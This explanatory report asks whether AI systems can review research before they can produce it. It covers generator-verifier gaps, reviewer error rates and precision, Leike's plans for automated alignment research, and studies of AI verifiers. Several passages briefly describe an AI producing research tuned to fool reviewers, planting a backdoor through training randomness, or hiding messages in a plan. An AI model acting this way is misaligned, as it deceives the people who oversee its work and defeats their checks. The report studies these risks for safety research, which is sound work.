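# Will AI systems be able to review research before they can produce it?

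## What would it mean for AI to review research before it can produce it?

AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn to write prose and computer code from huge amounts of text) now both produce and review research. They produce it by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and writing papers, and they review it by reading work by people or other AI systems and judging whether it is sound. The two abilities may not arrive together, and researchers disagree about which one people will be able to rely on first. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), claims in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that judging work, including academic research, is easier than doing it. A commenter on his 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that this advantage disappears once producers tune their work to impress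 the reviewer.

The order matters because several plans would have AI systems review research that other AI systems produce faster than people can read it. If AI can produce research at that rate before it can review it well, flawed results that read well can accumulate while neither people nor AI systems are able to tell them from sound ones.

### Producing research and reviewing it

Research begins with an unanswered question worth answering. The researcher forms a hypothesis specific enough to be wrong and chooses a method that could show that it is. The researcher then runs the experiment (or, in mathematics, attempts a proof), analyzes the results, and writes up a claim with the evidence for it. Real projects rarely go through these steps just once and in order. After an odd measurement, researchers return to the method and sometimes change the question. The ability to produce research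 means being able to do all of this, from an open question to a sound new result, including choosing the question, method and evidence. A system that only runs experiments designed by others has part of that ability.

A reviewer starts with a finished paper or a research proposal and checks whether each step supports the next. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2025, lists the kind of questions that come up in sciences such as biology and physics: whether the result is interesting, whether the hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions follow, and whether the mathematics is right. Reviewing ability includes finding errors, checking the support for claims, and assessing overall quality, as well as judging whether the work is new and important enough to publish, as a journal referee does. A system could be good at some of these tasks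 and bad at others. For example, it might find every algebra error in a proof but be unable to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

The two abilities also overlap, since every competent producer reviews. Researchers reread their drafts, distrust results that look too clean, and throw away most of their ideas before sharing them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, showed the same overlap in language models. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, write a critique of it, and rewrite the summary using the critique. The larger models improved their own summaries this way, while the small ones gained little or nothing. Generating several rewrites without a written critique and choosing the best worked at least as well for the same amount of computation, but that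 choice also relied on the model's own judgement of flaws.

Reviewing also requires producing, because a reviewer has to write objections, counterexamples or requests for further experiments. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models could recognize a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and they saw no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models got larger. The explanation is often more useful than the verdict to an author who has to fix the paper or an editor who has to decide whether to believe the reviewer.

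### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer who must accept or reject can make two kinds of error. In an example from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a language model may deny that Paris is the capital of France, or agree that London is. For research, the false-reject rate is the share of sound work that a reviewer turns down. The false-accept rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of unsound work that a reviewer passes. The share of accepted papers that are unsound also depends on how much of the submitted work was unsound, so a false-accept rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of accepted papers are unsound.

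A reviewer can get its false-reject rate to zero by accepting everything, or its false-accept rate to zero by rejecting everything. Ideally, both would be zero. Computer scientists call the two halves of this ideal completeness and soundness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines them for a setting in which one model, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier. Completeness means that the verifier accepts every correct answer the prover gives, and soundness means that it accepts no incorrect answer, however cunning the argument for it. Soundness is much stricter than a low false-accept rate on ordinary submissions, whose authors were not trying to deceive anyone.

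Accuracy figures for reviewers need a correction for guessing. Let α be the share of unsound work in the pile. The overall share of correct verdicts is then

(1 − α) × (1 − false-reject rate) + α × (1 − false-accept rate),

and someone who always gives the commoner verdict scores whichever is larger, α or 1 − α, without reading a word. Davidson and colleagues subtract that amount. Where nine submissions in ten are unsound, 90% correct verdicts earn a reviewer nothing. The score also depends on what the unsound work looks like. As they point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject London, and a test with crude planted errors is a poor guide to how a reviewer will do on subtle ones.

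### Three meanings of "first"

A claim about which ability comes first needs a standard for each job. It can mean any of the following:

- (a) AI matches human experts in one role earlier than in the other.
- (b) A given model recognises good results that it cannot produce.
- (c) AI becomes reliable enough to work without a human check in one role earlier than in the other.

"Reviewer-first" and "producer-first" name the two possible orders in which AI systems reach a stated standard. Under (a), the standard is the performance of human experts, which may be high in one role and low in the other. Meaning (b) compares two abilities of one model at one moment, so it involves no human standard and, strictly speaking, no dates. Under (c), the standard depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a laboratory may let software choose which of a thousand cheap experiments to run next but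 still want a person to approve the toxicity data.

The three can give different answers for the same system. A hypothetical chemistry system gets 100 open questions and returns sound new answers to 30 and flawed answers to the rest, while human chemists with the same time and equipment answer 25 soundly. After other teams have settled all 100 questions, the system reviews two write-ups for each, one sound and one with a serious flaw. It accepts 20% of the flawed write-ups and rejects 20% of the sound ones, so 80% of its verdicts are right. It does no worse on the 70 questions for which its own answers were flawed. The chemists get 90% of their verdicts right.

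This system is producer-first under meaning (a), because it is now better than the experts at producing but still worse than they are at reviewing. Reviewing is ahead under meaning (b), because the system tells good answers from bad far more often than chance on questions it could not answer. Under meaning (c), the system does neither well enough for a university that requires a false-accept rate below 5% and will not act on results of which 70 in 100 are unsound. If the university only wants a first screening of posters for a student workshop, a false-accept rate of 20% may be good enough, and the same system is then reviewer-first under (c).

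Meanings (a) and (b) differ because people, too, can recognise more than they can produce. The gap between judging and doing is wider for the chemists than for the machine. So a model can be better at recognising than at producing throughout its development and still catch up with people at producing first. Evidence that models check better than they create supports (b), but doesn't by itself bear on (a) or (c).

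### The generator-verifier gap

The usual measure for meaning (b) is the generator-verifier gap, which here means how well a system recognises good work minus how well it produces it. The raw scores are not on the same scale, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but answers no open questions. One fair way to compare them is to rescale the reviewing score so that guessing counts as 0% and perfection as 100%. The invented chemistry system gets 80% of its verdicts right where guessing would get 50%, so its rescaled score is 60%. It produces sound answers 30% of the time, so the gap is 30 points. Saunders and colleagues' "GD gap" is likewise the amount by which a model's discrimination, its ability to tell good answers from bad, exceeds its generation.

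Other papers use the same name, or a similar one, for different quantities, so the numbers can't be compared across papers.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as how much a model's average output quality improves when a verifier filters or reweights the output. Suppose the chemistry system screens its own 100 answers with the error rates given above. It keeps 24 of the 30 sound answers and 14 of the 70 flawed ones, so the share of sound answers rises from 30% to 63% (24 of 38), a gap of 33 points. This report calls that gap the verifier gain. It depends heavily on the producer. As Song and colleagues note, if a model is already right 99% of the time, a verifier can add at most one point. Even an excellent reviewer may therefore have a tiny verifier gain.

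*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap in almost the opposite way, so that a large gap means checking fails, whereas under the definition above it means checking is well ahead. In the paper, a model makes many attempts at each problem and a verifier picks one. The gap is the share of problems on which at least one attempt was correct, minus the share on which the verifier picked a correct one. If the model's attempts include a correct answer on 90% of the problems and the verifier picks a correct one on 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A perfect verifier would bring it to zero.

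Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and producing. A gap is factual when a fact is easier to recognise than to recall, computational when a solution is easier to check than to find, and aesthetic when, for example, a reader can recognise great prose but could never write it. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, which is meaning (b) in its simplest form. Reviewing a research paper requires all three kinds of judgement, so being able to confirm facts before recalling them is weak evidence about whether a model can tell an important paper from a dull one.

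*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, measures something closer to research. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own work step by step, and their judgments were compared with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, every model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had got right. This is evidence for (b), but weaker than it looks. A model that got 60% of its steps right could judge 60% of them correctly by approving every step, so only the excess over 60% would count as recognition.

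### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

All these rates and gaps rest on the assumption that someone can determine which work is sound, which is safer for some tasks than for others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper's findings imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Most research falls somewhere on the spectrum between the two, and even tasks that look crisp involve many small judgement calls about what to measure, how to interpret an odd result and which results to show.

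Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of spotting a bus in a photograph, which people do correctly even though nobody can write down the rule. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they cite 19th-century physicists, most of whom accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, without good evidence for it. A panel of these physicists in 1880 might well have rejected a paper that denied the aether. An AI reviewer graded on its agreement with that panel would then have got a perfect score by making the same mistake. On tasks like this, meaning (a) relies on a poor standard, and the error rates that meaning (c) needs are hard to estimate. Research taste, the judgement about which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing, is at the fuzzy end.

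### Automated alignment research

Much of the debate about whether AI will be able to review research before it can produce it concerns automated alignment research, the use of AI systems to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have it work on aligning far more capable systems. He wanted to hand over as many of the field's daily tasks to AI as possible.

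AI systems already do some parts of research. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that over the course of 2025 Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, came to write almost all research code, run standard procedures such as evaluations mostly by itself, and do most of the transcript reading. He also thinks that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste may become the bottleneck. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents working on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false) and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model reads). The agents could see how well they scored on a metric, which makes the task fairly crisp, but judging whether a good score means a better-behaved model is fuzzier.

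Bowkis and colleagues sketch how this could develop. Early on, people set the research goals and put together the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. Later, AI agents devise the metrics and lines of research and increasingly write the assessment too, while people read the results and decide where resources go, as a funding body does with its grants. By then AI systems produce most of the research and people review it, in some plans with help from AI reviewers.

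## Why might checking research be easier than doing it?

The usual argument that AI systems will be able to review research before they can produce it is that finding a solution may require trying many candidates, most of them wrong, while checking a solution requires testing only one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, uses sudoku as an example. The solver tries many numbers against the constraints, but anyone can check a completed grid in moments. Research also involves a lot of search. A published paper usually leaves out the abandoned hypotheses and unproductive experiments, and a reviewer doesn't have to repeat them.

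### Finding a solution and checking one

Suppose someone asks which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051. The simplest method is to try dividing it by each prime in order. The first one that works is the 23rd prime, 83, and the other factor is 97. Someone who already has 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication.

The difference grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's blog, uses two primes of 1,000 digits each. Multiplying them by the method taught in school takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a split second. Recovering them from the product by trying primes in order would mean rejecting more than 10^995 primes before reaching the first factor. Faster methods exist, but no published method comes close to factoring a number this large, and internet security depends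 on factoring being this hard.

In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that are also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes are different, although nobody has proved it. A standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, the problem of finding values for a formula's true-or-false variables that make the formula true. A formula with nine variables has 512 possible assignments of values, and each extra variable doubles the number, but checking one assignment takes a single pass through the formula.

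The example of NP is weaker evidence than it seems, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that NP shows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". NP doesn't show whether research is one of those problems.

Whether checking is easier depends on whether the reviewer wants to show that the research is flawed or that it is sound. One counterexample shows that a theorem is false, so a correct report of a flaw is often quick to confirm. Showing that the research is sound means showing that every step is right, and there is usually no comparably short way to do that. In the satisfiability problem, similarly, one assignment of values proves that a formula can be true, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every formula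 that can't be. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* pointed out that seeing a whole plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that it contains no hidden message, even if there is none.

### When checking is as hard as doing, or harder

Some checks just repeat the work. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and the only way to check a claimed hash is to compute it again from the file. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts a measurement but can't fault the method may have to run the whole experiment again. Saunders and colleagues warn that checks can also be circular. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require answers to hard economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

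Other checks are harder than the original task. It is easy to hash a picture of a dog, but very difficult to tell whether a given string is the hash of a dog picture. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number has exactly two prime factors may require factoring it. It is also easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

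In these cases the maker knows something the checker doesn't, such as the picture, the two primes or why the program stops, and the checker can ask for it. One commenter gave the example of asking for a program that halts and getting one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic. The commenter thought the checker should respond "try again". A reviewer with this policy rejects some sound work but doesn't have to settle borderline cases. The post's defender replied that an adversary would look for programs that seem obviously fine to the checker but aren't. So for research, a lot depends on whether the producer can show the evidence and whether the producer is trying to deceive.

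### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure the difference between producing and checking in a single model. They put three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answers that come out:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of one answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model makes several attempts and picks the one it considers least likely to have a flaw.
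- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model criticises each attempt, a person judges how valid and severe the criticisms are, and the attempt with the least serious flaw wins.

The GD gap, introduced above, is D minus G. The GC gap, C minus G, measures how much the model's written criticism helps a person choose between its answers. The CD gap, D minus C, is large when a model can detect flaws that it can't point out.

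Saunders and colleagues expected D to be at least as high as G because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. A simpler reason is that choosing between attempts with better-than-chance judgement gives a better result on average than taking one at random, so G could beat D only if the model tended to prefer its worse answers. There might still be no GD gap if the model could already avoid every flaw it understood.

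Choosing among several attempts, known as rejection sampling, also closes the GD gap. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts and never misjudges an answer. It has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and over 99% in 50. The model now produces answers as well as it judges them, and its developers can train it on the answers it selected. So a lead in recognising good work may not last, because developers can use it to improve the model's own work. This takes little time or compute for short answers. It takes much more if each attempt is a month of experiments, and it fails if none of the attempts is any good.

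In the main experiments, the model chose between two attempts. The researchers scored it by how often its choice beat the first attempt, with a tie counting as half. Even a perfect judge could score only 75%, because half the time the first attempt is better, and choosing it counts as a tie.

They tested five language models of different capability. They trained each model on answering, judging and criticising together, so that it could use the same knowledge for criticising as for answering. The main task was the summarising described earlier, with more than 6,000 questions on over 2,000 passages, and people judged the results. They also used four artificial tasks that a program could grade: adding six-digit numbers, solving satisfiability problems, putting words in alphabetical order and answering multiple-choice questions about a text.

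The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, both may have grown slightly with scale, so the models seem to have stayed better at recognising good work than at producing it as they improved. The CD gap on summaries was also positive and did not narrow. On the artificial tasks, where a program judged the criticisms instead of a person, the CD gap was positive for satisfiability but negative for addition and the reading questions, where choosing by the checked criticisms gave better answers than choosing by the models' own verdicts. With scale, the gap may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it moved in the opposite direction on the reading questions.

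These models are now old and were weak even at summarising, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The grading was also unreliable, and some summaries counted as flawless in the gap measurements were probably flawed. In a related experiment, people found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries without help and in 78% when they could see criticisms written by the model. The researchers had not used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a score, and did not know whether the trends would hold with it.

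Leike, a co-author, reported in December 2022 that the team had since struggled to find a clean example of the CD gap in toy tasks or in a set of coding problems made for the purpose. He considered this mildly good news but worried that the gap had not shrunk with model size. *Hard2Verify* later found that recognition was ahead in advanced mathematics, though, as described above, some of that lead could come from approving every step.

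### Leike's case for alignment research

Leike claims that judging is easier than doing in alignment research too. He argued for this most fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), starting with NP problems and moving on to everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match even if they can't play like professionals. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies judge their employees' work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do, and if those judgements were worthless, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

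His evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, the committees agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

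The 77% agreement rate needs a correction for chance, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since both could follow the same fashion or overlook the same error. Leike admits that evaluating research is notoriously difficult and that people game measures such as citation counts. He says only that his claim seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is a much less ambitious goal than advancing science.

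One of his own examples is a market where evaluation fails. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills without expensive laboratory equipment, and as a result many products contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims. Fields where checking research requires a long experiment are more like the supplement market than the smartphone market.

He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would struggle with it even without AI. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution independently. Scientists do make progress by persuading each other, so reviewing must work to some extent.

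Leike expects AI assistance to extend the advantage. In the talk he describes a language model that writes a large body of code with bugs too subtle for people to find. If a second model points out a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, a person can check that report much more easily than find the bug. Saunders and colleagues had tested this kind of help on summaries in which people had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with model-written criticisms. The share of the readers' criticisms that were valid barely changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so they weren't accepting whatever the model suggested. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that is not very hard for people.

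Leike takes some exceptions seriously. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers also can't run suspicious code just to see what it does, and he thinks rewriting the code could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Another difficulty is related to the CD gap. A model might have a reliable intuition that a number is prime, and write code that relies on it, without being able to give any evidence. An AI assistant could point out that the evidence is missing, and people would have to throw the code away even if it worked. Leike accepts this drawback. A plan that relies on evaluation can survive many false rejections if AI labour is cheap, but it loses any good research whose merits the producer can't explain. Carlsmith adopts Leike's goal of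 an AI alignment researcher at the level of top human experts, and his survey of what could go wrong begins with problems of evaluation.

### Research that only looks good

The discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* was largely about the objection that training a system to write proposals human reviewers find promising also rewards proposals that fool them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide once someone optimises for it.

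One commenter illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of them would work. A system that picks at random among the promising ones has a 1 in 2^100 chance of finding one that works, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising doesn't improve those odds. Longer review would help. The follow-up guess was that 2^300 proposals would pass a quick check during training, and 2^150 would still convince a leading researcher after five years of thought. On these numbers, even the five-year review leaves about a quadrillion convincing proposals for each one that works.

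A defender of Leike's view replied that the same count applies to people, and would imply that almost everything people write that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. The count also gives this result for any reviewer who isn't nearly perfect, which the defender found hard to believe. Fooling people is easier than doing good work in a brief review, but the defender expected the reverse to become true quite quickly in a long one, with informed critics pointing out holes.

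The critics also replied that human researchers can see some of the reasoning that produced a proposal and trust it partly for that reason. Human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody selected them from an enormous number of alternatives for looking right. Reviewers of human work therefore rely partly on the author's honesty, and they may not be able to rely on an AI system's. The counting argument is weak as an estimate, because real producers don't choose at random among persuasive documents. But it does show that a success rate measured on human papers needn't carry over to a system trained against the same reviewers. One participant noted that a system that only imitates existing alignment research would put no more pressure of this kind on reviewers than the field does now.

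Another commenter thought that people are too easily convinced by human proposals, rather than too hard to convince as Leike worried, because informal arguments can look good and contain hidden flaws. The commenter cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography, and gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what attacks a good cipher must resist, and there is still no proof that it is secure. The reply was that recognising a good cipher is still easier than inventing one, and recognising an attack is easier than devising it. Both points can be true, because a single check may take experts in a mature field little effort even though the field spent decades learning how to check. Alignment research is a much younger field than cryptography.

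The two sides came closest to agreement on the point that fields differ. The defender thought good work was much easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, physics and computer science, and put alignment somewhere in the middle, with some strands easier to evaluate than others. A critic accepted this, and argued that evaluation is easy where researchers have precise formulations of the things they care about, which alignment doesn't have yet. The defender answered that precise formulations are themselves easier to recognise than to invent. The critic's examples mostly support the claim that recognition is not trivial, which is weaker than the claim that it is as hard as generation.

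Leike argues that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can write them. He told the commenters that the strongest version of the claim, on which unaided people would never accept a bad proposal, was unlikely to be true.

### How much a reviewer has to catch

Some of the disagreement is about how many problems a reviewer must catch. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the post's defender argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, the defender argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The reply seems right for routine research, but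 it is less convincing when a developer relies on a result to keep a powerful system safe, because accepting one error could be enough to cause harm.

In a related exchange about secure software, one participant argued that a defender has to examine everything because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere, but that the flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. They had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone showed it to them. Another participant objected that a list of confirmed bugs, however long, is never a reason to believe that none are left.

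Aaron Scher made the most practical objection, in response to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner wrote that he takes months or years to write a paper but can tell in a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good. Scher suspected that people get this impression from correctly recognizing terrible papers. A reviewer of automated alignment research would also have to distinguish acceptable papers from good and great ones, which means predicting whether their insights will be useful later.

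That can take a whole field years. Scher cites psychology, where many papers built on findings that later failed to replicate. In machine learning, he writes, a year of work and dozens of papers had not settled whether DPO or PPO, two popular methods of training models on human preferences, was better for the most advanced systems. He allows that some mistakes may be tolerable if AI systems explore many directions in parallel and follow up on each other's results, as long as nothing critical depends on a single paper. He thinks it very likely that evaluation is at least somewhat easier than generation, but he doubts that the difference is large enough to make automating alignment research much easier.

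The search argument therefore supports meaning (b), that a model can recognise good results it can't produce, in fields such as mathematics and programming, where much of the checking is quick. How far it applies to fuzzier research is still disputed. The argument can't be used to predict when AI will gain either ability, because human reviewers also avoid the search. Nor can it be used to estimate how often an AI reviewer would accept flawed work, so it can't show that one would be reliable enough to work alone.

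## How reliable must an AI reviewer be, compared with an AI producer?

Meaning (c) concerns when AI becomes reliable enough to work without a human check, and the answer can differ between the two roles even for equally capable systems. A producer that fails 19 times in 20 can still be valuable if someone can easily discard the failures. A reviewer that decides which results people rely on must make far fewer mistakes, because nobody rechecks the papers it accepts.

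### Producers, gates and assistants

Suppose an AI system searching for proofs needs 20 attempts on average to find one, a success rate of 5%. If a program can check the proofs, the failures use only computing time, and the mathematician never sees them. Without a check, rare successes are hard to use. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, found many mathematics problems that a model solved only occasionally in 10,000 attempts, so picking its most common answer would usually miss the correct one. A low success rate is therefore acceptable in a producer only if someone or something else can check its work. If people use the work unchecked, the producer has to be as reliable as they need the results to be.

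An AI reviewer can assist human reviewers or decide alone which papers to accept. When it decides alone, wrongly accepting a paper does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because it puts flawed results into use rather than only wasting good work.

An assistant gives its objections to a person, who makes the decision. It might raise ten objections to a paper, of which two are real flaws. If each takes five minutes to check, the person finds two flaws in 50 minutes. That is a good use of time for a paper that a safety decision depends on, even though 80% of the objections were wrong. The assistant doesn't have to find every flaw either, because the person still reads the paper. Saunders and colleagues found that even rather weak models helped readers in this way. This help is only safe while people keep looking for flaws themselves. Once they treat a lack of objections as approval, the assistant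 is in effect deciding which papers pass.

### From error rates to precision

A gate's precision is the share of the papers it accepts that are in fact sound. Let *s* be the producer's success rate, which is the share of submitted papers that are sound. Sound papers that the reviewer accepts make up *s* × (1 − false-reject rate) of all submissions, and unsound papers that it accepts make up (1 − *s*) × false-accept rate. So

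precision = *s* × (1 − false-reject rate) / [*s* × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − *s*) × false-accept rate].

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of papers are sound, and that the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, 50 are sound, and the reviewer accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 unsound papers. Only 45 of the 140 accepted papers are sound, or about 32%, although 90% of the reviewer's verdicts are right. If half of the papers were sound, the same reviewer would accept 450 sound papers and 50 unsound ones, so 90% of the accepted papers would be sound.

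The table gives more results for this imaginary reviewer. The last column shows the false-accept rate it would need to reach 95% precision while still accepting 90% of sound papers.

| Producer's success rate | Precision with a 10% false-accept rate | False-accept rate needed for 95% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 32% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 69% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 4.7% |
| 68% | 95% | 10% |

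When the reviewer accepts a paper, the odds that the paper is sound are multiplied by the share of sound papers it accepts divided by the share of unsound papers it accepts. Here that is 90% divided by 10%, or nine, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19. A precision of 95% means odds of 19:1, which would require multiplying the original odds by 361. Accepting every sound paper would only raise precision from 32% to 34%, so almost all of the improvement has to come from accepting fewer unsound papers.

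A false-accept rate of 0.25% is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would need about 1,200 papers known to be flawed, and the reviewer would have to reject every one.

An AI reviewer that decides which papers to accept needs higher precision the more harm a false accept does. If acting on a flawed result does four times as much harm as acting on a sound one does good, using the accepted papers does more good than harm only when more than 80% of them are sound. If it does 19 times as much harm, more than 95% must be sound.

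A real project came close to the 32% in the example. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers. Of the 200 that people could grade definitively, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63, or 31.5%, were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that already existed in the literature, and the problems were chosen by the database's labels without a separate check that each was open.

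The verifier was still useful, because the team didn't have enough experts to check answers to all 700 problems. But discarding the failures took a lot of skilled work. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, first cut the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then examined. The slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. A low success rate is a much bigger problem when checking takes this much effort.

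### How much a reviewer adds

In the invented example, the verifier gain (precision minus the producer's unfiltered success rate) is 27 percentage points when 5% of papers are sound and 40 percentage points when half are.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines as both solvers and verifiers. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Of the nine benchmarks, three consisted of generated puzzles (satisfiability problems, sudoku and matrix multiplication), two of school and competition mathematics, and four of questions that test common sense or knowledge of the natural and social sciences. As a verifier, each model saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and then declared the answer correct or incorrect.

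The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In self-verification, a model judged its own answers.
- In same-family verification, it judged answers from models of other sizes in the same series.
- In cross-family verification, it judged answers from other series.

They also checked that the calculated gain predicts how much retrying improves accuracy. With 12 of the models, they let every solver try up to ten times, stopping when a given verifier accepted an answer. The improvement in accuracy followed the calculated gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

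Self-verification brought the smallest gains, and better solvers did not gain more from it. Cross-family verification generally brought the largest gains. False-accept rates largely explain this. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. So overall accuracy, the figure developers are most likely to quote, can rise while the reviewer gets worse at catching mistakes from its own model family.

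Reasoning post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to work through problems step by step, sharpened this contrast. The researchers compared Qwen models before and after it. Average problem-solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 series and by 35.4% for Qwen3. When judging their own answers, the trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. They became substantially better at judging answers from other model families, with Qwen3 improving the most.

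Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models are more likely to accept answers that resemble their own. They found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's, even when the two models came from different families. The second is that strong models already check their work while solving, so another check adds little. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

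Gains were also larger on Sudoku, satisfiability and the mathematics problems than on questions of fact, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as a solver. This fits the search argument, and it is a bad sign for AI review of the parts of a research paper that a reviewer can only judge by knowing the field.

These results come from small and medium-sized open models, none near today's frontier, working on short problems with known answers. The verifier gave a single verdict on each finished answer, with no experiments to inspect and no author to question. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to research than their size.

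### Harder mistakes and shared mistakes

Strong models may also judge themselves badly because their mistakes are harder for anyone to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed a similar pattern. Weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

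So the false-accept rate in the precision formula isn't a fixed property of the reviewer. In the invented example, raising the producer's success rate from 5% to 50% raised precision from 32% to 90%, but only because the false-accept rate stayed at 10%. If that rate had risen to 83% as the producer improved, precision would have been 52%, just two points above the producer's success rate. Developers who test a reviewer on last year's papers could easily miss such a rise in false accepts.

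Mistakes that are harder to catch probably explain some of what Lu and colleagues found. Post-training a model that judges itself changes both the producer and the reviewer, while the producers stay mostly the same when it judges models from other families. But shared mistakes matter too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own provider or family.

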